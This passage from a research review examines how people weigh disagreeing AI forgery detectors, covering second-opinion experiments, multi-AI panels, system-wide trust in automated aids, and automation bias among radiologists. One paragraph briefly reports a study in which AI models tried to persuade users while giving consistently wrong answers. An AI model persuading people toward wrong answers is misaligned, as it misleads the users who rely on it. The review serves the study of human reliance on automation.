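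An analyst interpreting such a split needs the error rates and base rate that a fused score also requires, and must know what each detector looks for and whether it processed the file. Singh and colleagues recommend giving no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector have returned a score. Their system gave a fused score of a 99.85% chance of AI generation when four of the five scores were missing and the fifth indicated "real".

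How often the detectors err together is the hardest thing to learn. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't show this, because a shared error that contradicts nothing looks exactly like a shared correct answer. Even when an organisation knows which of its test files are forged, comparing detectors two at a time isn't enough. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found that on open-ended questions, every model was wrong at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates based on correlations between pairs suggested.

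An easier check is to count how often the detectors split. If five detectors are each about 80% accurate and err independently, they should split three to two on about 26% of cases. A much lower figure suggests shared errors, although Sasahara and colleagues warn that very easy cases or detectors of unequal accuracy can produce the same pattern.

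## Whether people use disagreement when it is shown to them

A disagreement between detectors helps an analyst only if it changes decisions that would otherwise have been wrong. An analyst who trusts a detector less whenever another one contradicts it will reject more of its wrong verdicts, but also more of its right ones. Whether the analyst becomes more accurate depends on how often the detector is right, and on whether the other detectors contradict it mostly when it is wrong.

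Researchers have tested whether people use disagreement by giving them an AI's verdict and a second source that could agree or disagree with it. All the participants were recruited online, and none of the tasks involved forgeries, scans or baggage.

### A second opinion on every case

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the verdicts of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. One group saw nothing else. Three other groups also saw a second opinion on every review, from another worker who had judged it earlier without the AI. These second opinions came from workers who had agreed with the AI 77% of the time for one group, 50% for another and 30% for the third.

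All three groups that saw second opinions followed the AI less than the group that saw none. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over 20 reviews the average participant corrected 0.6 more of its errors but rejected 0.9 more of its right verdicts. Accuracy did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, second opinions would raise accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

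Disagreement had almost the same effect whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with participants who saw no second opinion, those who saw a worker from the 77% group disagree with the AI had about 70% lower odds of following it when it was right and 68% lower odds when it was wrong. Participants who saw another worker agree with the AI were no more likely to follow it than those who saw no second opinion.

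Participants also paid little attention to how good the second opinions were. The agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed with the AI least were right on only about 42% of the reviews, which is worse than chance, while those who agreed with it most were right on about 72%. Yet the less accurate workers' opinions reduced over-reliance more.

In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues used the same opinions but told some participants that another AI had produced them. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. Over-reliance fell significantly in every group except the one whose supposed second AI mostly agreed with the first. Because people had written all the opinions, the experiment tested the effect of the label, not how people respond to the kinds of mistakes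 a real second AI makes.

The median participant finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, although the 20 reviews came to at least 5,600 words. Few people can have read them properly, so most had little to go on except the verdicts. Lu and colleagues think this is realistic for paid data labelling. It is much less realistic for an analyst who spends ten minutes on a video and can compare the detectors' results with what they have seen.

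### Asking for a second opinion

An analyst could also start with one result and open the others only when in doubt. In a third experiment, with 336 people, Lu and colleagues let two groups click a button to see a second opinion from another worker. Most people never clicked it. Thirty-one people clicked at least once in the group whose second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, compared with 44 in the group whose second opinions mostly disagreed.

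The researchers compared these 31 people with participants who had no button but were similar in age, education and other respects. The 31 followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for the matched participants, and their under-reliance was not significantly higher. They were also right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the matched participants, but that difference could be due to chance. Among the 44 people whose second opinions mostly disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, as in the earlier experiments.

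This is the most encouraging result for second opinions, but it is weak evidence. The researchers selected the 31 people after the experiment, based on what they had done in it. People who click may also read more carefully, and matching them by age or education doesn't correct for that. They also asked for a second opinion almost as often when the AI was right (47% of reviews) as when it was wrong (51%).

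Under-reliance also rose in the group that could ask for second opinions as a whole, although about two-thirds of that group never saw one. The opinions can't have influenced people who didn't read them. The button for requesting an opinion may have suggested that the AI needed checking, or the groups may have differed by chance.

### An AI that always disagrees

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) tested a more extreme case, in which a second AI always contradicted the first. They asked 178 people whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The first AI was wrong on eight of the reviews, so the second was right on those eight and wrong on the other 12.

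There were four groups of about 45 people:

- The first group saw only the first AI's verdict.
- The second also saw a highlighted copy of the review, marking the words that supported the verdict.
- The third saw all of this plus the second AI's opposite verdict, with its own highlighted words.
- The fourth saw the first AI's verdict with words highlighted both for and against it.

People who saw the second AI followed the first one's wrong verdicts significantly less often than those who saw only its supporting words. They also followed those verdicts less often than the fourth group, who saw evidence on both sides from a single AI. Having more to read or seeing some contrary evidence therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, and a contradiction from a separate model seems to matter more than doubts within one model.

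Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had simply rejected more correct advice as well. But that drop would probably have been far too small to detect with groups of 45 people. If people followed the AI ten percentage points less often, whether it was right or wrong, then with 12 right verdicts and eight wrong ones they would lose six points of overall accuracy on the right verdicts and gain four on the wrong ones, a net loss of two points.

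A later comparison suggests that something like this did happen. Another 45 people judged the same reviews with no AI and were right 61% of the time. The researchers also measured how closely people's answers matched the first AI's, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who never saw the AI scored 0.12, and people who saw its verdict with supporting words scored 0.34. Those who also saw the second AI scored about the same as people with no AI.

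The second AI mostly cancelled the influence of the first. This did not reduce people's accuracy here, because the first AI was right on only 60% of these reviews and people did just as well alone. The researchers had picked reviews on which the two AIs disagreed, and the first AI was right on 87% of reviews in general. Analysts who went back to their own judgement at every conflict would lose accuracy wherever the better detector was still more reliable than they were.

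Every participant in this experiment who learned that the models disagreed also saw both models' explanations. The experiment therefore could not show the effect of adding explanations to a simple signal of disagreement, although Mishra and colleagues cite it as showing that adding them can increase over-reliance.

### Panels of three and five AIs

With three or more AIs, people can see how large the majority is as well as whether the AIs disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 online workers in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person did one of three tasks: predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again. For each of 50 predictions, they gave their own answer, read every AI's answer and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

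Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. People's first answers were right 64% of the time. On the income task, people with three AIs reached 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the median rose from about 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and people with five AIs did not do significantly better than people with one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from five AIs.

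If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote of three would have been right 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%. The errors probably weren't independent, because all the AIs were simple models trained on the same 500 cases. People may have gained little from the fourth and fifth AIs partly because those AIs added little information.

The size of the majority strongly affected whether people changed their minds. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of three AIs.

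| Task | Vote | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| | 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
| | 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| | 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

On the income task, people kept their own right answer only 21% of the time against a unanimous wrong panel, but 60% of the time if one AI dissented. The dissenter also made them less willing to accept right answers. In each row of the table, people switched to wrong answers about as often as to right ones. They responded strongly to the vote but could hardly tell, for a given vote, whether the majority was right. (Unanimous panels were seldom wrong, so some of these figures rest on few cases per person.)

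Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance caused by pressure to conform. The response could also be reasonable, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. Someone with no better evidence should therefore follow them more, although this inevitably leads to more mistakes when the whole panel is wrong. To avoid those mistakes without losing the benefit, people would need some other way to recognise a wrong unanimous verdict.

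Psychologists distinguish between conforming because other people probably know better and conforming to avoid standing out. The evidence for the second kind is weak here. Participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers checked whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AIs more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Only three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

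Making the AIs seem more human did not change this much. In a second study, 88 new participants received advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. They were no more accurate than people with the plain panel and relied on the AIs about as much. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with a majority, but others said they simply treated it as a vote.

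A 3–2 vote was the least useful to people with five AIs. It did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the three tasks, while a 4–1 vote improved it on all three. When the majority of three was right, people who had started out wrong switched only 31% of the time on the income task, 22% on reoffending and 24% on dating. People with a single AI that was right switched 59%, 36% and 42% of the time.

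If the AIs erred independently, this would be a mistake, because a 3–2 majority would be exactly as reliable as one AI. People seem to have treated it as less reliable, and they may have had some reason to, since the cases that divided the panel were probably harder than average. Either way, five results that split 3–2 took longer to read than one result and had less influence.

### Agreement as false proof

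The experiments so far don't show how much of people's response is to the conflict itself, because AI advice is often worse when sources conflict. Mishra and colleagues removed this difference in their used-car experiment. They chose cars so that the AI's overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right.

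The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only on cars where the verdicts agreed. The researchers had expected them to help most on cars where they conflicted. The table combines results from people who saw written explanations and people who didn't.

| The AI's separate verdicts | What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
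| | Separate verdicts too | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| | Separate verdicts too | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People who could see that the separate verdicts conflicted behaved like people who couldn't see it. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more good advice but caught a third fewer errors. Their accuracy on cars where the verdicts agreed rose by 3.8 points, only because the AI was usually right.

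The agreement was also weaker evidence than it looked, because one language model, GPT-5.1, had produced all the verdicts in separate runs. If the model had learned something false about car prices, that error could affect both the photograph verdict and the specification verdict. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which people counted sources that relied on one another as separate support for a claim, even though the researchers had told them not to.

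The reasons people ignored the conflicts are less clear. Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and the researchers had barred the AI from mentioning one in its overall explanation. The photograph verdict also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may have learned to discount it. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the overall verdict always matched one of the two separate ones in a conflict, so anyone who counted the three verdicts on the screen would have seen two against one. The researchers did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts.

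The finding is less certain than the nearly identical percentages make it look. Each person saw only two cars on which the separate verdicts conflicted and the overall verdict was wrong, and 120 people saw each type of display. Showing the separate verdicts could therefore have raised or lowered the share of errors caught by about nine percentage points without the experiment reliably detecting it.

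People caught more of the AI's errors on cars with conflicting verdicts even when they couldn't see the conflict. Those cars may have had features that made a wrong verdict easier to spot, such as a cheap-looking interior despite an impressive specification. If so, an organisation could use conflicts to choose which cases people examine, even if those people made no use of the conflict. But the comparison involved only eight wrongly judged cars of each kind, and the difference could be due to chance.

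### Whether agreement predicted correctness

These experiments seem to contradict each other. People followed the AI less when a second opinion disagreed with it, but conflicting verdicts on used cars had no effect. Judging which participants responded sensibly requires knowing how often the AI was wrong in each situation. The film-review figures below come from the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report.

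| Experiment | AI wrong when the sources agreed | AI wrong when they conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, second opinions that agreed 77% of the time | 20% | 43% |
| Film reviews, 50% of the time | 23% | 27% |
| Film reviews, 30% of the time | 22% | 26% |
| Hotel reviews | No such cases | 40% |
| Used cars | 25% | 25% |

On used cars, the AI was just as reliable when its separate verdicts conflicted, so ignoring a conflict was not a mistake, but treating agreement as proof was. In the first film-review group, the AI was twice as likely to be wrong when its verdicts disagreed, so people had good reason to trust it less. In the other two groups, disagreement had almost no bearing on whether the AI was wrong, yet people still trusted it less.

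How often two sources agree doesn't show whether their disagreements are informative. The workers who agreed with the AI on 77% of the film reviews contradicted it on 40% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones. Another source could agree with all five of the AI's errors and contradict about five of its 15 right verdicts. It would agree with the AI just as often, but every contradiction would be misleading. An analyst who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell these two sources apart.

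The hotel review study can't show whether people distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones, because every review came with a conflict. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panel experiment, people were right to give more weight to unanimous votes, but the experiment did not test what people would do if unanimous votes were no more likely to be correct. Together, the results suggest that people respond to how a conflict looks on the screen and pay little attention to how much it reveals about errors.

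How the disagreement is displayed may therefore matter a great deal. In the film and hotel experiments, the contradiction came from a separate person or AI, and nothing on the screen resolved it. The used-car display showed an overall verdict beside the conflicting ones, and people may have assumed that the system had already taken the conflict into account. A per-detector display with a fused score resembles the used-car display, while one without a fused score is closer to the film and hotel experiments. No experiment here compared the two kinds of display directly.

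If the fused score weighs the conflict correctly, analysts are right not to adjust for it a second time. They should pay attention to the conflict only if they have information the formula leaves out, for example that one detector can't handle the file. The used-car buyers had no such information, so the experiment on them is a poor test of what specialists would do.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that visible agreement can't reassure people. This might work at first, but once users understood the rule, they would infer that the detectors agreed whenever the separate verdicts weren't shown.

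### Training and feedback

Participants had little chance to learn what a disagreement meant. The used-car buyers never found out whether they were right, and the people who consulted panels saw the correct answers only for three practice cases. Analysts who regularly learn the outcome of their cases could do better.

Analysts would need to see many outcomes to learn such a pattern, though. In the film-review group where the AI was wrong on 43% of conflicts and 20% of agreements, participants saw 20 cases. By a standard statistical calculation, someone recording every result would need about 180 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference. An analyst working from memory would probably need more, and new versions of the detectors could change the pattern before the analyst learned it.

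People learn even more slowly when targets are rare. In most of these experiments, both answers were common, but in the running example of 10,000 videos, detectors A and B conflict on 2,608, of which only 34 are forged. An analyst might examine dozens of conflicts before finding a forgery. If they cleared a forged video, they might never learn of the mistake, so the feedback would make the absence of a flag look more trustworthy than it was.

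An organisation can learn faster than any one analyst by pooling everyone's results. It could then display, for instance, that 3% of videos turn out to be forged when A alarms and B doesn't. This statement would serve much the same purpose as a fused score, but the analyst would also see which detectors disagreed. Mishra and colleagues recommend testing displays that explain what a conflict implies about reliability.

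Some of the findings seem more likely than others to hold for trained analysts. The film-review workers worked quickly, which probably exaggerated the effect of second opinions, because people who haven't read a review have little reason to prefer one verdict to another. The used-car buyers' indifference to conflict may not carry over to analysts, since many specialists have learned which tools fail on which material. But analysts could well still treat agreement as proof. Even one who knows a lot about video may not know that two detectors were trained on the same data, since companies often don't disclose it.

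Studies of professionals at work can help settle this, but only if they record cases where detectors disagree. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 148 radiologists who used an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The study recorded when a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's prediction to view it, and how often the final diagnosis differed from the AI's. Similar records would have shown whether the used-car buyers looked at the separate verdicts. But the radiologists had only one detector, so the study can't show what they would do if a second one disagreed.

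Some of the fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed do get conflicting results from detectors. Interviews can show that they compare several tools' results, but not how often this leads them to the right answer. A newsroom could measure that by recording each analyst's verdict before and after they see the detectors' results, and later checking both verdicts against what the investigation established.

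## Whether people judge each detector separately

When two detectors disagree, an analyst needs a separate opinion of each to decide which one to believe more. If the analyst has what psychologists call component-specific trust, a mistake by one detector lowers their trust in that detector and leaves their trust in the others unchanged. An analyst with system-wide trust treats the detectors as one unit, so one detector's mistakes change their trust in all of them. A per-detector display is much less useful to someone with system-wide trust, because they respond to every detector in much the same way.

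### Gauges with automated aids

The earliest experiments suggested that people can judge automated components separately. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes work by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people's trust in it could change without affecting their trust in the other two.

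Later experiments mostly found the opposite. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. People combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of the system's reliability rather than judging each aid by its own record. Someone who did this with a perfect aid and one that was right 75% of the time would treat both as about 88% reliable.

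Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) explain in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010 because, with only two, the bad aid was half of the system. The new design had three perfect aids for each imperfect one. Rice and Geels also dropped the second task and had the imperfect aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms, but the distrust still spread. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but trust was still largely system-wide, judging by how often people agreed with each aid.

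*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2013) tested up to eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. If people had simply averaged the aids' accuracy, they would have rated the seven perfect aids at about 96%. The bad aid's errors still affected how people used the perfect ones. Its false alarms reduced people's willingness to act on the other aids' alarms, and to trust that all was well when those aids were silent, more than its misses did.

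If this holds for forgery detectors, the tool that raises the most false alarms would reduce analysts' trust in the other tools the most. An analyst tired of false alarms from forensic tools might start to dismiss AI classifiers' alarms too, even though the classifiers' alarms are the most worth acting on.

Making the components easier to tell apart has had mixed results. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2016) replaced the gauges with four drones that recognised targets automatically. According to Lopez and colleagues, feedback on every drone's performance stopped people from trusting all four equally, but one unreliable drone still lowered trust in the reliable ones. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and others, using drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes worked no better than using identical ones.

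Researchers call any spillover between components system-wide trust, so the label covers both people who treat all the components alike and people who distinguish them imperfectly. Most participants were undergraduates, though Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* describes a test with 16 experienced fighter pilots for which data collection was still under way.

### When a bad component makes a good one look better

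An unreliable aid doesn't always make people trust another aid less. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), people searched videos of office buildings for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs, with help from two agents of the same or different reliability. People relied more on the better agent, so they could tell the two apart. But each agent's record also biased how people saw and used the other, and the direction of the bias depended on whether people thought they were working with two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

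People find it hard enough to judge one aid. To choose reliability levels for the main experiment, Ross gave 120 people a single aid that was right between 75% and 99% of the time, without telling them how reliable it was. After 120 videos, people rated the aids that were right 95% and 99% of the time as significantly more trustworthy than the 75% aid. Ratings of the aids that were right 80%, 85% or 90% of the time were not significantly higher, although with 20 people per aid a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. (People agreed with the better aids more often, but some of that is automatic. Anyone who is usually right will agree more often with a more accurate aid, even if they ignore it.)

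Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the components by giving them different voices. In their study, 82 students used a simulated smart home with automated lighting in four rooms, and could set the lights by hand instead. Half heard one voice assistant for the whole house, and half heard a different voice for each room. All four systems worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room system failed 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often students used the automation.

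| Voices | Room | Trust before | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| | Other three | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four | Living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| | Other three | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices produced component-specific trust, because trust in the three rooms where the automation worked stayed the same. With one voice, failures in the living room changed trust in every room. The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how much students used the automation.

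By the end, students with one voice distinguished the working rooms from the failing one more clearly, rating them 44 points higher, compared with 18 points for students with four voices. The three working rooms had no failures throughout, so students who came to trust them more were becoming more accurate. Lopez and colleagues consider the possibility that the students with one voice had judged the system more accurately, but prefer the explanation that their trust was system-wide. For an analyst choosing between two detectors, the gap in trust matters more than whether trust in the better one has stayed constant.

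People may also differ in how one detector affects their judgement of another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a study by Chung and Yang of how each participant judged one agent in the presence of another. Some participants pulled the two ratings together, fewer pushed them apart, and others showed no bias. An average across participants can therefore hide opposite biases, and a display that corrects one person's bias could worsen another's.

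### What pooled trust costs

The running example of detector A and the weaker detector B shows where pooled trust does harm. An analyst who treats the two as interchangeable might assume that both have the average hit rate of 80% and the average false-alarm rate of 15%. The table compares the resulting estimates with the correct ones, assuming the detectors err independently.

| Detectors that alarm | Correct chance of forgery | Estimate with pooled trust |
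|---|---|---|
| A and B | 24% | 22% |
| A only | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| B only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Neither | 0.04% | 0.06% |

Pooled trust does little harm when the detectors agree. When they conflict, an analyst who pools trust makes the same estimate whichever detector raised the alarm. B's poor record lowers that estimate, so the analyst underrates A's lone alarms by more than half and lets forgeries through. The analyst also overrates B's lone alarms about threefold, because A's good record raises the estimate, and wastes time on genuine videos.

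The evidence is stronger for the first harm. Most of the gauge experiments tested how an unreliable aid affected trust in perfect ones, and Lopez and colleagues report that this effect can slow people's responses and make them check good aids unnecessarily. They also cite a 2011 flight simulation in which system-wide trust worsened performance with every subsystem, reliable or not. Keller and Rice's finding that people form a single overall figure implies the second harm, that a good aid raises trust in a bad one. In the smart home, though, trust in the failing room fell sharply even when three other rooms worked perfectly.

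### One master alarm or several distinct ones

If people respond to separate components as a unit, separate signals may not improve their decisions. Ho (2006) tested this in *Integrating Automobile Multiple Intelligent Warning Systems*, using distracted drivers in a driving simulator. Four systems warned of collisions ahead, collisions from behind, and drifting out of the lane to the left or right. Some drivers heard the same master alarm for every danger, and others heard a different sound for each. The ratio of true to false alarms was 3:1 in one scenario and 1:3 in another.

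Drivers reacted no faster or more accurately with distinct alarms than with the master alarm, although they preferred the distinct ones. Reliability mattered more, as unreliable warnings cut the accuracy of drivers' responses by more than 40%. The fact-checkers who want to see more of how the detectors work could likewise prefer a separate display for each detector without making better decisions with it.

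Ho's master alarm is only loosely comparable to a fused score. It sounded whenever any of the four systems did, without weighing one against another. The systems also detected different dangers, so a front-collision alarm did not contradict a silent lane alarm. A driver who hears an unspecific alarm can also look at the road, whereas an analyst who looks at a forged video may see nothing wrong.

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues studied a situation closer to the analyst's. Participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and the two could conflict. Many people made little use of either. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the aid better than the supposed human shifted towards the aid in the first half of the task. In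 the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted whose advice they followed.

This suggests that a per-detector display could also fail if analysts respond to conflicting advisers by ignoring both, which wastes the better one's advice. Analysts may also initially prefer one adviser because they like it, and liking may have little to do with accuracy.

### Learning each detector's record

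Analysts could in principle overcome system-wide trust by learning how each detector performs. Experiments with recent AI systems suggest that people learn slowly from feedback and carry expectations into tasks where those expectations don't apply.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was different for each task. People's opinions of the system partly carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next.

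The same could happen with a detector such as AI or Not, whose alarms are much stronger evidence on images than on videos. An analyst who had learned to trust its alarms on images would probably trust them too much on videos at first.

Biswas and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Suppose an analyst expects a detector to be right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from 20 past cases. The detector then gets 10 of the next 20 right. Counting all 40 cases equally gives 28 right, or 70%. An analyst who lowered their estimate by half as much as warranted would expect 80%.

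Feedback also has to overcome high initial trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people discussed questions with AI models that tried to persuade them. In one experiment, reliance on the models was 83% on the first trial. Feedback taught people to rely less on unhelpful models, but reliance fell to about the level of chance only when people were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful. Each person had only one adviser at a time, so the study doesn't show whether people can track the records of several advisers separately.

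An AI arbiter wouldn't necessarily judge each detector separately either. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied AI agents that could check one another's work in a game. After one agent failed and recovered, some models became suspicious of agents that had never failed, and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models went back to checking widely. Failures that came close together caused much more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. These results come from five or ten runs per condition, so the differences between models are uncertain. An organisation that uses an agent to weigh its detectors should still test whether a run of errors from one detector changes how the agent treats the others.

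### When pooled trust is reasonable

One detector's failure is often evidence about the others, because many detectors share training data, methods or a maker. System-wide trust is therefore not necessarily a bias.

Suppose that two detectors, C and D, normally miss 10% of forgeries, but miss 60% of those from any generator that has defeated them. A new generator appears, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that it has defeated C. The analyst then learns that C has missed a forgery from this generator. The chance that it has defeated C rises to 60%:

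(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

If D uses the same method as C, so that whatever defeats C also defeats D, the analyst should now expect D to miss 40% of the generator's forgeries instead of 20%. System-wide trust is right in this case. It is wrong if D works in an unrelated way, because C's failure is then no reason to trust D less.

Some of the evidence for system-wide trust is weaker than it looks. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and 120 others to imagine a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. People who read about the failure also had less trust in other devices, such as the autopilot or the brakes. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* reports a similar flight experiment in which trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks. But someone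 who finds one fault in a rental car has some reason to wonder how well the company maintains the rest of the car.

In both of Rice and colleagues' scenarios, people who said they felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in lost trust in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. No other characteristic the researchers measured, including age, income and knowledge of automation, helped predict the loss.

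Participants' responses in the gauge experiments are harder to defend as good reasoning. Geels and colleagues gave people information and feedback about the aids that should have shown them that one aid's errors did not extend to the others, yet people still largely trusted or distrusted the aids as a group.

People also seem to assume too readily that AI systems are alike. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about government services such as unemployment benefits. Participants generalized from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than they generalized from one official's mistake to another official. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. They point out that government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various suppliers, so the systems are unlikely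 to be similar.

Four newer experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found that people generalise AI errors more than human ones, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly found that an immoral act by one chatbot lowered people's moral opinion of chatbots in general. None of these studies asked people to use several detectors, and a belief about AI in general may matter less to an analyst who works with the same tools every day.

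Pooled trust can also be the safer policy when every component has to work. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if all its subsystems work, so an operator should stop using all of them once one becomes unreliable. An analyst using forgery detectors, however, can drop one and keep using the rest.

Analysts need to let their trust in one detector affect their trust in another only to the extent that the two make the same errors. A display could help by grouping tools that share a method or a supplier, and by showing each group's record on the kind of material under examination. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) notes that few studies have considered where users draw the boundaries of a system. For instance, nobody knows whether analysts are more likely to judge five detectors as a single system when the results appear in one window than when they open five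 separate websites.

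## How expertise and time pressure change reliance

Most participants in the experiments on conflicting results were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Professional analysts know their material better, but many have too little time to examine it properly. The evidence only partly supports the idea that expertise makes people rely less on detectors. Whether time pressure makes them rely more seems to depend on how often the alarms are right.

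### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

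| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

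The value of experience therefore depends on how often the AI fails. When the AI's suggestions are right 70% of the time, as in the last 40 cases, these figures give an overall accuracy of 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time, the gap would shrink to about four points. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might then conclude that it no longer needed its most experienced readers, although they would still catch far more of the AI's errors.

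The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. Sánchez points out that the system made errors much more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did measure performance without AI. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

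Three residents with a year or less of neuroradiology experience were certain that 63.3% of these harmless structures were not aneurysms without the AI, but only 23.3% with the AI's marks. Among three board-certified radiologists, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Among three board-certified neuroradiologists, it stayed at 63.3%.

The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about experts. An AI that marks an aneurysm points to one place, and a specialist who has seen hundreds of vessel loops can look there and dismiss a false mark. A BI-RADS rating is a choice between neighbouring categories, and often no single feature of the image determines the right one, so a wrong category is harder to disprove than a wrong mark. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may also explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection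 than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested this directly.

The aneurysm study was also very small. Its result for experts comes from three people and 30 ratings, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The mammography experiment gives better evidence that experts can be misled. Trained professionals in other fields have made similar mistakes. Airport screeners missed more knives when the detector marked something else, and pilots shut down a healthy engine.

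### Who gains from AI help

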